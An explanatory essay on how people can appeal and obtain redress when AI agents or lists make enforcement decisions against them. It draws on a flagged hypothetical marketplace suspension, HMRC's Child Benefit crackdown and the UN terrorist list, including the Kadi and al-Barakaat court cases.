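# Appeal and redress for enforcement decisions made by AI agents

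## What does it mean to appeal a decision made by an AI agent?

An appeal is a request that someone with the power to change a decision examine it again. Courts, tax offices and employers have long heard appeals against decisions made by people. Companies and governments now let software make some decisions. It suspends accounts, stops payments and marks people as fraudulent or dangerous, sometimes before any person has looked at the case. The newest software of this kind is the AI agent, a system that gathers information, decides and acts over several steps without a person directing each one. The agency or company that deploys an agent, called its operator, is responsible for its decisions. There are few tested ways for people to get wrong decisions changed when millions of people are affected. The main precedent is the UN's list of terrorist suspects, which at first allowed no appeals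 and gained an independent reviewer only after people on it had gone to court.

### One suspension, from signal to effect

*Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a seller who faced two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. Amazon reinstated the seller's listing, then blocked the whole account three days later.

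Suppose that a marketplace had given a case like this to an agent. (The details from here on are invented.) The signal is a fraud score that rises with refund demands. The agent reads the complaints, pulls the shipping records, searches the web for the supplier and compares the account with others the marketplace has closed for fraud. It finds that the seller ships from the same warehouse address as two of those accounts. It concludes that the account probably belongs to a counterfeiting ring and writes two paragraphs of reasons for the case file. It then suspends the account, holds back £9,000 of sales income and sends a fraud marker to the payment processor. This all takes four minutes. The seller receives a notice about suspicious activity, with a link to a form.

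The agent was wrong. A rival had placed the fake orders, and the warehouse belongs to a storage firm with several hundred small clients. Meanwhile the seller cannot pay for the next shipment of stock.

The suspension is an enforcement decision, which imposes a burden on someone for an alleged breach or threat. It is based on a designation, because the agent put the seller in a category, fraudster, that triggers burdens. The designation has already spread further than the suspension, since the payment company now has it too. The decision is a false positive because the seller had done nothing to warrant it.

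Appeals are needed even when the software works exactly as its designers intended. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that anyone who decides on probabilities accepts some wrong decisions in advance. If an operator suspends every account whose probability of fraud exceeds 95%, and its estimates are perfectly accurate, up to one in twenty suspended sellers will still be innocent. Over a million suspensions, that could mean 50,000 people.

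Redress is what the operator does to repair a wrongful decision, and it includes more than reversal. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) adopts a list from UN human rights guidance: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees that the wrong will not recur. Lifting the suspension would give the seller only partial restitution. It would not recall the marker from the payment company or make up for the lost sales.

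### Who or what decides

Software can take part in such a decision in three ways. It can flag a case for a person to decide, and the appellant can then ask that person what they considered. It can decide by itself according to a fixed rule or a score, in which case the dispute is mostly about whether the data were right and the rule was sensible. Or an agent can gather the evidence, decide, write the reasons and act, as in the seller's case.

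A deployment can move from one arrangement to another. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) documents how the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), moved from flagging towards automatic decisions within a year. HMRC pays Child Benefit, which people generally lose if they move abroad. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. Experienced staff then checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because they found signs of a current UK job, before anyone lost a payment. HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of the remaining claimants, suspended their payments at once and found 61% of them ineligible.

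The experienced staff were not available for the wider rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. A match now led straight to a suspended payment if it passed a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under enquiry. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries this way. According to *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026), more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning. Some of them had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic, so the data recorded only their departure. The National Audit Office does not call the rollout automated, and staff still decided whether to end a claim permanently. But the suspensions, which caused the harm, followed from the matches much as they would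 have under a fixed rule.

Meta's enforcement systems are the closest documented case to an AI agent making enforcement decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a move to "AI-first enforcement" on Facebook and Instagram wherever the new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools run on large language models. In one example from Meta (2026), the software detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each harmless by itself, and identified an account takeover. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but an AI assistant now helps users see why Meta removed their content and how they can appeal. Meta does not call its enforcement systems agents or explain in its announcements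 how far they look for evidence themselves. There is little public evidence about fully agentic enforcement, so most of what is known about appeals comes from simpler systems.

### What an agent changes for the person appealing

With a fixed rule, the operator knows beforehand which facts will count and could list them for anyone who asked, but an agent chooses its facts case by case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes agents that query outside databases or search the web to check the context of a suspect claim, in effect running a separate investigation for each flagged item. This can improve decisions, but it also makes them harder to contest. The suspended seller would naturally respond to the counterfeit complaints with genuine supplier invoices, but these would be irrelevant because the decision depended on a warehouse address that nobody had mentioned.

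The agent also writes the reasons for its own decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann and Turk, 2026) discusses gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a developer's written policy and returns a decision with an explanation. The paper warns that putting rules into a model's instructions does not fully govern its behaviour. If that is right, an explanation that cites the policy is weak evidence that the policy produced the decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a related danger it calls substitution, in which the system that acted may also supply the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify the act. A human reviewer who opens the seller's file will probably start with the agent's two paragraphs, which may well be persuasive.

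The consequences of a decision can also reach other companies. The marketplace can lift its own suspension, but the payment company still has a fraud marker from a trusted partner and no particular reason to doubt it. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator can hold a complete technical record of what an agent did while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no route to a correction. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for mechanisms that would make an agent's actions answerable. Control over the agent's tools was clearly visible in 40 documents, monitoring records in 37, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in one. They picked documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a mechanism that nobody has written about may still exist. Even so, the large gap suggests that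 builders have put more effort into controlling and monitoring agents than into letting affected people challenge what agents do.

Finally, the agent that reviews a case may not behave like the one that decided it. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave various models forum posts and comments challenging those posts, and measured how often each model declined to respond. Two successive OpenAI models differed by 28 percentage points on the same material. On a forum about building computers, an agent running on Claude declined 32% of the challenges in its default configuration and 7% in another configuration with a newer model version. The first figure has a margin of error of 15 points, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to the instructions and software around the model, not the model itself. The test concerned replies to comments, not suspensions. However,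 *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that in ordinary moderation, minor rewording of a policy can change a language model's decision about the same content.

Running the agent again on the seller's file is an awkward way to handle an appeal because it produces a new decision without checking the old one. If the second run clears the seller, the reason might be the evidence or a recent update to the agent. To find out what went wrong the first time, a reviewer would need the model version, the instructions, the tools and the material the agent collected, all as they were when it made the original decision.

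### Contesting a decision and adapting to it

Contestability is the degree to which someone can show that a past decision about them was wrong and have it changed. Recourse is what they could change about themselves to get a better decision next time. Pi and Proctor, like many people, use both terms interchangeably with "redress", but the difference matters in practice.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) illustrates recourse with a job applicant rejected by a CV filter. The applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview, and can look for one without disputing the rejection. An example of contestability is the student, discussed by Freiesleben and colleagues, whose school wrongly accuses her of cheating in an exam. Advice on how to look less suspicious in the next exam is no use to her, because she wants the finding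 overturned.

Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative, since the person accepts the decision and the institution helps. Contesting is adversarial. The person starts from the belief that something went wrong, and the institution may prefer that nobody find the error, because of the embarrassment or the liability. The burden of finding it nevertheless falls on the person. Huang and Grote therefore distinguish two standards of evidence, a lower one for triggering a review and a higher one for overturning the decision. A letter from the storage firm, confirming that it has hundreds of clients at that address, ought to get the seller a review. Whether it should also get the account back depends on what else the agent found. (Freiesleben and colleagues have tried to work out formally which kinds of evidence should suffice.)

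An operator can offer recourse in place of contestability without people noticing. For example, the marketplace's form may require the seller to explain how they will prevent future violations, but give them nowhere to say that there was no violation. A seller who did nothing wrong must then either admit to a violation or stay suspended.

### What appeals are for

The obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors. On this view, a good system finds as many false positives as possible, quickly and cheaply, and how it finds them matters little.

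A second purpose of an appeal is to treat people as entitled to an answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people's acceptance of a decision depends on whether they had a voice, whether the process was neutral, whether it treated them with respect and whether they could understand the explanation. These things also matter to people who lose their appeals. In *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon*, Foran (2026) reported on an Ontario customer who asked the company why it had banned her and reached only chatbots. She complained about having nobody to ask as well as about the ban.

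Appeals can also discipline the decision-maker by forcing it to explain itself and face consequences for its mistakes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems from this angle. Institutions often resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting how people could complain, or making strategic concessions. The sample consists of prominent, well-documented disputes, many of them lawsuits and campaigns, so the findings may not describe an ordinary appeal through a web form. Even in an ordinary appeal, though, a concession to one person can leave the system unchanged.

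A process that serves one of the three purposes usually serves the others, but HMRC's rollout shows that it may not. Once the problems had become obvious, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on people whose payments it had already suspended, and by mid-November 2025 it had automatically restored payments to around 40% of the eligible claimants. This corrected errors well, and far faster than thousands of individual hearings would have. It was a poor answer to claimants, because HMRC sent apologies but restored these payments without hearing from the people affected. There was some discipline, in that HMRC changed the process after a surge of calls, press coverage and questions in Parliament. Compensation can have done very little to prompt that change, since by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each, against estimated gross savings of £60 million.

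The seller's appeal could also succeed in some ways and fail in others. The marketplace might assign a careful human reviewer who listens, explains the warehouse match and restores the account with an apology. The seller would have both a correction and an answer, but if nobody told the agent's developers about the storage firm, the firm's other clients would remain exposed to the same mistake. Or the marketplace might reinstate everyone who appeals. That would correct every false positive that anyone contested, but it would also let real counterfeiters back in, and the operator would not learn which suspensions had been wrong.

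## How did people come to be on the UN terrorist list without any appeal?

The UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states whose decisions bind all UN members, made its terrorist list using sanctions, a tool designed for use against governments. In the 1990s, the Council placed full embargoes on Iraq, Haiti and the former Yugoslavia. The embargo on Iraq harmed ordinary people so much that diplomats looked for something narrower. Between 1998 and 2002, Switzerland, Germany and Sweden hosted meetings on targeted sanctions, which would restrict chosen people and goods and spare the rest of the population.

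Few of the planners of targeted sanctions considered what someone could do if they were wrongly listed. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) reports that there was no formal discussion at the Swiss meetings of due process for individuals, which includes the right to know an accusation and answer it. It quotes a senior UN official who recalled that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". The planners assumed that the targets would be politically prominent people, to whom different standards of protection applied. The *Stockholm Process Final Report* (Wallensteen, Eriksson and Staibano) likewise describes targeted sanctions as aimed at "significant national decision-makers". A minister under sanctions usually knows what the Council wants and can get them lifted by changing policy, which someone wrongly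 accused of helping terrorists cannot do.

### From the Taliban to anyone associated with bin Laden

In *Security Council resolution 1267 (1999) on the situation in Afghanistan*, the Council demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden for trial over the bombing of two US embassies. It ordered all states to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft until the Taliban complied. It also set up the 1267 Committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members, to decide which funds and aircraft the sanctions covered. The committee could grant exemptions for humanitarian need, but the resolution gave it no procedure for hearing someone who disputed a designation. The first person it named, in April 2000, was the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, the kind of target the planners had in mind.

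In resolution 1333 of December 2000, the Council widened the sanctions and told the committee to keep a list of people and bodies associated with bin Laden, using information from states and regional organisations. The EU's Court of First Instance notes in *Abdirisak Aden, Abdulaziz Ali, Ahmed Yusuf and Al Barakaat International Foundation* (2002) that these measures were to last 12 months, after which the Council would decide whether to extend them. In resolution 1390 of January 2002, the Council ended the flight ban and some export restrictions on Afghanistan but kept the freeze. It again promised a review after 12 months, but this time it would either continue the measures or improve them, according to an EU text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria. The sanctions now had no expiry date and no longer depended on events in one country.

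### How a name got onto the list

The Watson Institute's *Strengthening Targeted Sanctions Through Fair and Clear Procedures* (2006) is the fullest account of the procedure. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland commissioned it, and the institute's researchers interviewed more than three dozen diplomats, UN officials and others.

To propose a listing, a state sent the committee a name and a statement of case, which gave its grounds. The Council did not require background information until 2004 or a detailed statement until 2005, and the quality still varied after that. One submission reportedly gave six detailed paragraphs on each of three people, while another gave a single general paragraph to justify 74 names. A member stopped the committee from listing those 74 by placing a hold on them.

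The other members had two days to object, which the committee had extended to five by early 2006. If nobody did, the person went on the list. The committee worked by consensus, so any member could block a name, but there were good reasons not to. Because of the time difference from New York, the ministries that needed to review the proposal might already have closed for the day. Objecting also meant spending time on a dispute with the proposing state, which could disrupt other business between the two governments. The proposing state sometimes told selected members up to three weeks ahead, which made objections rarer but left the remaining members with only the official period.

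Committee members saw the statement of case but often weren't told where its information came from. The country where the person lived did not automatically see it unless it had a seat on the Council. The committee did not warn the person beforehand, because someone who knows a freeze is coming can empty the account. Afterwards it published the name and left governments to inform the person, and some people reportedly found out from unofficial sources. From 2005 the Council asked governments to explain the sanctions and the removal procedure in writing, but did not ask them to give the reasons for the listing.

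The UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, even where another treaty conflicts with them. In the EU, the European Commission copied new names into an annex to a regulation that applied directly in every member country. Banks then had to block all movement of the person's money, and nobody could make funds available to them, so in principle an employer could not pay them. Many banks now use software to find customers who match the list, which causes further errors. In court, the EU institutions did not deny that they had copied names without checking whether the listings were justified, and said they had a duty to copy them.

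A listing had no end date, and removing a name required the same consensus as adding one. A person was listed if no committee member objected within two days, and a single member's objection to removal could then keep them listed indefinitely.

### The Somali Swedes

On 7 November 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on al-Barakaat, a network that sent money to Somalia, and on people connected with it. Two days later the UN's 1267 Committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin, Abdirisak Aden, Abdulaziz Ali and Ahmed Yusuf, along with the Barakaat foundation in the Stockholm suburb of Spånga. The EU copied the names onto its own list on 12 November.

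Somalia had no banking system. A customer in Sweden would pay the foundation. The foundation then emailed a trusted contact in Somalia, who paid the customer's relatives. It charged 5% and passed on 3.5% to al-Barakaat's bank in the United Arab Emirates. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, the network had more than 180 offices in 40 countries, and the UN itself relied on it to move money for relief work in Somalia.

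Al-Barakaat was accused of being a fundraising front for al-Qaeda (Banks, 2002). US intelligence reports alleged that bin Laden was a silent partner in the business and that it had supplied weapons to a Somali Islamist group. The 9/11 Commission's staff found reasons for caution. A US embassy that passed on some of the most detailed claims in 1999 warned that it could not confirm them and that its sources might be spreading rumours about rivals. The FBI closed a criminal investigation in 1998 without establishing what the transfers were for, then opened another a year later. The allegations concerned the network and its founder, and the three men told the court that nobody had ever claimed they had broken a law. They were suspected because of their association with the network, like the seller who shared a warehouse address with counterfeiters.

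The freeze prevented them from making any financial transaction. Yusuf, who had worked for the foundation, lost his job and received death threats. Aden's study grant stopped. Two of the families lost their housing benefit. When the men wanted to sue the banks, insurers refused to cover their legal costs because of the sanctions. Agence Europe, in *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations*, puts the foundation's frozen money at almost one million kronor, or about €100,000.

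Local officials paid Yusuf and his wife 7,936 kronor in social assistance for March 2002, in postal orders that she cashed. Sweden acknowledged in its contribution to CAHDI's *The implementation of United Nations sanctions* (2006), a Council of Europe database, that the sanctions then had no explicit exemption for basic expenses. It said that its municipalities had put their duty to support citizens ahead of their obligations under the sanctions. The men pointed out that breaching the sanctions was a crime in Sweden, so they could not be sure that the payments were legal.

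In May 2002 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend the freeze while their case continued, partly because he found that these benefits gave them enough support to wait for a judgment. He also found that money could compensate for financial losses later, and that a suspension would repair their reputations no better than winning the case would. The foundation had been forced to close, but he did not consider that serious damage because it was a non-profit body.

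Meanwhile the men had tried to persuade the committee itself. Statewatch's *USA puts three Swedish citizens on UN terrorist list* (2002) reports that Sweden's prime minister and foreign minister did not react to the listing at first, and demanded evidence only after a public outcry. The United States replied that it did not need to show any. Material eventually reached Sweden, but the Security Police found no substance in it. By March 2002 most of the committee favoured lifting the sanctions on the men, but three states objected and the men stayed on the list.

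The committee finally removed Aden and Ali on 26 August 2002, along with another man and three businesses. The United Nations' *1267 Committee Approves Deletion of Three Individuals and Three Entities* (2002) attributes the decision to information from two member states and gives no further reasons. Nobody with power over the list conceded that it had been wrong about the two Swedes, and US officials denied that listing them had been a mistake. The officials said the men had sworn that they knew of no terrorist financing through al-Barakaat and had shown that they had cut all ties with it. The sworn statement disputed the accusation, but cutting ties was recourse, because the men got off the list partly by changing what they did.

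Yusuf was not in the August group. The United States removed him from its own list only on 24 August 2006, according to Export Law Blog's *Yusaf Ahmed Ali Removed from SDN List* (2006), which spells his name differently. The wider case against al-Barakaat was never clearly resolved. When the UN removed the network's founder from its Al-Qaida list in 2012, it moved him to the list for Somalia and Eritrea, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes One Individual and 17 Entities*. The United States kept sanctions on the network's companies until February 2020, according to Lester's *OFAC delists Somali companies from terrorism sanctions* (2020).

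Some lawyers defended Sweden's asset freeze. The Swedish Research Council's *Legal to freeze assets of UN blacklisted persons in Sweden* (2008) presents the view of Fredrik Stenhammar of Stockholm University that the freeze did not breach international law and that its critics were undermining UN sanctions. He may have been right about the law at the time, but Sweden's duty to obey the UN Security Council did not show that the Security Council had listed the right people.

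### Asking a government for help

The committee announced its first delisting procedure in August 2002, the same month Aden and Ali came off the list. A listed person could ask their country of citizenship or residence to take up the case with the state that had proposed the listing. If the two governments agreed, they could put the request to the committee, where any member could still object.

The committee refused to consider requests from individuals, so people on the list needed a government that was willing to help. Sweden was willing, after some public pressure. A dissident whose own government had proposed the listing would have had to ask that government to argue against it. The Watson Institute found that many critics thought the worst problem was the requests that never reached the committee, and nobody knew how many of those there were.

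A government willing to petition for someone's removal had no published criteria to follow and generally did not know what concerns had led the proposing state to seek the listing. Committee members could object without giving a reason or place a technical hold that lasted indefinitely. The outcome could depend on what the person had to offer, and one man came off the list after he cooperated with the authorities and testified against his accomplices. The committee also could not agree on what to do about listed people who had died.

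By March 2006 the list had 464 names, and the committee had removed 19 since it began, six of them in the August 2002 decision. The low total does not show how many people were wrongly listed. The Watson Institute itself noted that most of the court challenges concerned listings from the months just after the September 11 attacks, and that the rules had since improved. But the procedure had lost an unknown number of requests, so it could not show that the remaining listings were sound either.

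### The Focal Point

In a 2002 statement carried by Global Policy Forum, Human Rights Watch called for listed people to have the right to know the reasons, challenge the evidence and obtain a review. Security Council Report's *January 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) describes later pressure from a high-level UN panel in 2004 and a world summit in 2005, which called for fair and clear procedures. The Watson Institute proposed an office in the UN Secretariat to receive requests and a separate mechanism to review them, such as an ombudsman, a panel of experts or a court.

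In resolution 1730 of December 2006, the Council created the Focal Point, an office within the Secretariat branch that serves the sanctions committees. Listed people could now write to it directly, and it would pass their requests to the right committee even if their governments were unwilling to do so. The Focal Point did not assess whether a request had merit. It decided only whether a repeat request contained anything new.

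The states that had listed a person therefore still judged the request. Biersteker and van den Herik conclude that the original Focal Point gave people access to the Council but neither a fair hearing nor an effective remedy. Government support could still help. Aisha Qadhafi, who was under separate UN sanctions on Libya, used the Focal Point with the Libyan government's backing. The committee for those sanctions lifted her travel ban in October 2023, but her assets remained frozen.

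When the Council set up the Focal Point, Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed in October 2001, was already asking the European courts to strike down the freeze on his money.

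## What did the European courts demand of a listing?

The US, the UN and the EU all listed Kadi within a week, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the last judgment in his case. On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury named him as a terrorist, and the United States asked the UN to list him too. The UN's 1267 Committee did so on 17 October. Two days later the European Commission added him to the regulation that froze listed people's money across the EU.

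He sued in December. The case ran until July 2013 and produced four judgments, two from each level of the EU's courts. The General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, hears such cases first. The Court of Justice, often called the European Court of Justice, hears appeals.

### 2005: no review

In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the Court of First Instance ruled against Kadi. The EU regulation only copied the UN's decision, and the EU institutions had no say in whom to list. The judges reasoned that striking down the regulation for breaching EU fundamental rights would amount to striking down the UN's decision, which they had no power to do. They made an exception only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the small body of international rules that no state or organisation may set aside.

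The judges found nothing wrong by that standard. The freeze was temporary, and by then it had exemptions for food, rent and medicine. They also held that the EU did not have to hear Kadi's side, because nothing he said could have led it to change its position. This reasoning has some logic, but any body that acts on someone else's list without checking it could make the same argument.

In March 2002 his lawyers wrote to Saudi Arabia's representative at the UN to get his case before the committee, but they never received a reply. The court said that this had nothing to do with the EU. It conceded that "there is no judicial remedy available to the applicant" but held that the lack of one did not breach *jus cogens*.

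### 2008: reasons after the freeze

The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2008, after hearing the appeal together with one from the Barakaat foundation. The European Court of Justice (2008) pointed out that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not a Security Council resolution. The EU's treaties guarantee that its courts can test every EU measure against fundamental rights, and an international agreement cannot override that guarantee. The judges therefore had to carry out "in principle the full review" of the freeze.

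The Commission had argued that courts should not intervene as long as the UN offered listed people an acceptable chance to be heard. By then the Focal Point was open, so Kadi could write to the UN himself. The court found this inadequate, calling the procedure "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental" because every committee member had a veto, the applicant could not take part, and the committee did not have to explain a refusal.

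Kadi had a right to know the grounds for the freeze and to answer them. The EU need not give reasons or a hearing before it first lists a person, because a freeze has to come as a surprise. Once the money is frozen, surprise is no longer needed, so the authority must communicate its grounds as swiftly as possible. The person needs them to judge whether a case is worth bringing before the deadline for suing, and the court cannot review the listing without them.

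The EU Council, in which national ministers meet, had never told Kadi what the evidence against him was. It gave the judges none either, arguing that courts could not examine such evidence at all. The court concluded that it was therefore unable to review his listing, and that this in itself breached his right to a remedy. It accepted freezing terrorist suspects' money in principle, but found that the EU had severely restricted Kadi's property without ever letting him put his case.

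The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and the foundation, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months. If the freeze had ended at once, they could have moved their money before the EU adopted a replacement. The court had also found fault only with the procedure, so the freeze itself might still be justified. Three months gave the EU time to fix the procedure, and the judges kept the period short because of the freeze's effect on the people subject to it.

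### 2010: a hearing in form only

The UN committee supplied a few paragraphs summarizing its reasons for listing Kadi. The Commission sent him the summary on 22 October 2008, told him it intended to keep him on the list, and gave him until 10 November to comment. He disputed every allegation, enclosed documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped criminal inquiries into him, and asked to see the evidence. On 28 November the Commission adopted a new regulation, backdated to May 2002, that continued the freeze. It answered his comments ten days later.

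Kadi sued again and won. According to the General Court of the European Union's press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi's funds* (2010), the judges found that the Commission had respected his rights only in "the most formal and superficial sense". It had regarded itself as bound by the UN committee's findings and had made no real effort to refute his evidence. The Commission wanted the courts to review such decisions less strictly, but the General Court called that "a simulacrum" of effective review, according to *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* on the legal site Diritti Comparati. The General Court also said that legal criticisms of the 2008 judgment had some foundation, but that only the Court of Justice could deal with them.

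### 2013: the test

The Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other governments supported them. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeals. It rejected much of the General Court's reasoning but agreed with the result, and set out a test that EU courts still use.

The authority must disclose its reasons, which for a UN listing means at least the committee's summary, and then give the person a real chance to respond. Both steps can follow the freeze when someone is first listed, but they must come before any decision to keep that person on the list, because the freeze no longer depends on surprise.

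Next, the authority has to examine carefully and impartially whether its reasons are still well founded, given what the person has said. It must give individual, specific and concrete reasons for the sanctions, but it does not have to rebut every point the person makes. If the person's answers raise doubts, the authority may need to ask the UN committee for more information and, through the committee, the state that proposed the listing.

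If the person sues, the authority has to prove its reasons, and the person does not have to disprove them. The judges check whether the alleged facts are true, as well as whether they would justify a freeze. They can ask the authority for any relevant evidence, including confidential material. The authority does not have to hand over its whole file, but what it produces must support its reasons. If it produces nothing, the judges work from the summary, the person's answer and the authority's reply, and they disregard any reason that this material cannot support.

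A freeze is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, so the court will uphold a listing if a single reason is detailed, substantiated and sufficient by itself, even if all the others fail.

Under this test, the marketplace in the earlier example could still have suspended the seller without warning. But it would have had to disclose the warehouse match promptly, consider the storage firm's letter and, if challenged, prove that the match supported the suspension.

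Later courts have not strictly enforced every step. The legal journal eucrim reports a case in which the evidence file reached a Russian businessman, identified as OT, too late. The General Court upheld the listing anyway because he had not shown that earlier disclosure would have changed the outcome.

### The five allegations against Kadi

The General Court had found the UN committee's allegations, taken as a group, too vague. The Court of Justice examined each one separately, found four specific enough for Kadi to answer, and then considered whether those four had been proved.

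The first concerned the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that Kadi had helped to found and direct. The committee alleged that the charity had worked under an organisation co-founded by bin Laden and had joined al-Qaeda in 2001. Kadi agreed that he was a founding trustee but said that the charity had mainly relieved famine. He supplied its constitution and documents to show that it had stopped work by 1998. The Commission replied that an inactive charity could still exist in law and so could have joined al-Qaeda. But nobody produced evidence that it had, so Kadi's role in the charity did not prove a link between him and al-Qaeda.

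The committee also objected to a man Kadi had hired. In 1992 he put Shafiq Al-Ayadi in charge of the charity's European offices, on the recommendation of Wa'el Julaidan, who had fought alongside bin Laden in Afghanistan. Kadi admitted this too. He said Julaidan was working with him at the time on training for Croatian refugees, and that in 1992 he had no reason to suspect either man. The UN did not list them until 2001 and 2002. The Commission considered it irrelevant whether Kadi had known about Al-Ayadi's alleged ties to a Tunisian militant group. The court thought the hiring might have justified putting Kadi on the list in 2002, but that without further support it could not justify keeping him there in 2008, sixteen years after it happened.

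Another allegation rested on a statement attributed to Talad Fuad Kassem, the leader of an Islamist group. He had supposedly said in 1995 that the charity supported a battalion of foreign fighters in Bosnia. Kadi said he had never heard of Kassem and had never supported such fighters. The Commission said the statement partly corroborated its case. The judges had no way to check whether it was accurate, so they could not give it any weight.

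Kadi had also been a major shareholder in a Sarajevo bank where, according to the committee, people "may have" planned an attack on a US facility in Saudi Arabia. He said that he had invested for commercial reasons after the Bosnian war. He cited auditors' reports on the bank and a financial analyst's work for a Swiss magistrate, and said that none of it suggested the bank had funded terrorism. He added that the Saudi authorities would surely have questioned the bank's Saudi owner about such a plot, but never had. The court accepted the words "may have", since a listing can rest on suspicion. But the authority has to show that the suspicion is justified, and it had offered no evidence that the planning meetings took place.

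The last allegation was that Kadi's companies in Albania had passed money to extremists or employed them, and that bin Laden had provided working capital for four or five of the companies. The committee did not name the companies or the extremists and gave no dates. This allegation failed solely because it was so vague that Kadi could hardly have rebutted it.

The court did not declare Kadi innocent. It found that none of the allegations, as they stood before it, could justify the freeze.

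### Secret evidence

An authority may have good reasons to withhold evidence from the person it has listed, because disclosure could expose an informant or damage relations with the country that supplied the information. The 2013 judgment allows the authority to withhold evidence from that person, but the authority cannot rely on evidence it also withholds from the judges.

The judges first examine the material to decide whether the reasons for secrecy are sound. If the reasons are not sound, the authority can either disclose the material to the person or do without it. If they are, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary. They must also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person, who might have refuted it easily, had no chance to answer it. The judgment does not require special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers who argue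 against secret evidence on the person's behalf.

None of these procedures were used in Kadi's case. The Commission had no secret evidence to show, because the UN committee had sent it only the summary.

### Were the judges overreaching?

The governments mainly objected that courts were second-guessing security decisions. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides what threatens international peace. The governments said that if European judges could reopen its decisions, the sanctions would no longer apply uniformly, and countries in both the UN and the EU would face contradictory duties. They wanted the courts to intervene only when a listing was obviously mistaken.

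Kadi replied that the judges were not replacing anyone's political judgment, only making sure that the EU respected its own basic law when carrying out UN decisions. The court agreed, and legally the distinction holds. In practice the conflict remains, because after an annulment the member states still have a duty under the Charter to freeze the money but no longer have the EU regulation that does it. Biersteker and van den Herik recall fears at the time that European states would stop carrying out UN listings and that the obligation would then weaken in the rest of the world. But much of what the judges examined was routine work for courts rather than high policy, such as whether a charity that had apparently closed by 1998 joined al-Qaeda in 2001.

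Intelligence was a harder problem. The governments pointed out that the state proposing a listing usually gives its evidence to the UN committee in confidence, so the EU may never see it. If the EU had to prove the allegations anyway, they argued, a dangerous person could escape sanctions because the one government with the evidence would not share it. Kadi answered that the Commission had not even asked the committee for more. The court compromised by holding that the EU does not violate anyone's rights merely by failing to disclose evidence it does not have, but cannot rely on a reason it cannot prove. A state that withholds its intelligence therefore risks having the listing annulled, which gives it a motive to share, though some states will presumably prefer to lose the case.

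The governments also argued that the UN's own procedure had improved, especially since it had added an Ombudsperson to review listings independently. Kadi objected that the Ombudsperson could not compel states to cooperate and that applicants still could not see the evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the UN still did not guarantee effective judicial protection, and cited the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012).

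The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU and hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman on the UN list, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. A Swiss entry ban confined him there for about six years, although Swiss investigators had closed their case against him in 2005. The court held that Switzerland had not used what freedom it had to soften the sanctions, and that its courts had given him no effective way to challenge them. In *Al-Dulimi* (2016), a case about assets frozen under the UN's Iraq sanctions, it held that national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary unless the Security Council has explicitly ruled this out. Governments can meet this standard more easily than the EU's, which requires them to prove at least one reason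 for the listing.

### What Kadi won

Kadi waited eleven years and seven months for the final judgment. He had already won twice, but his money stayed frozen both times. In 2008 the court left the freeze in place until the EU could replace it. In 2010 the appeal kept the freeze in place, because a General Court ruling against a regulation does not take effect until any appeal has failed.

The UN ended the freeze. The 1267 Committee removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson, and the EU did the same within days. The Court of Justice heard the appeal on 16 October, after he was off both lists, but the case still mattered to him. The judges explained that an annulment erases the listing as if it had never existed, which may restore a person's reputation or serve as a form of reparation for non-financial harm.

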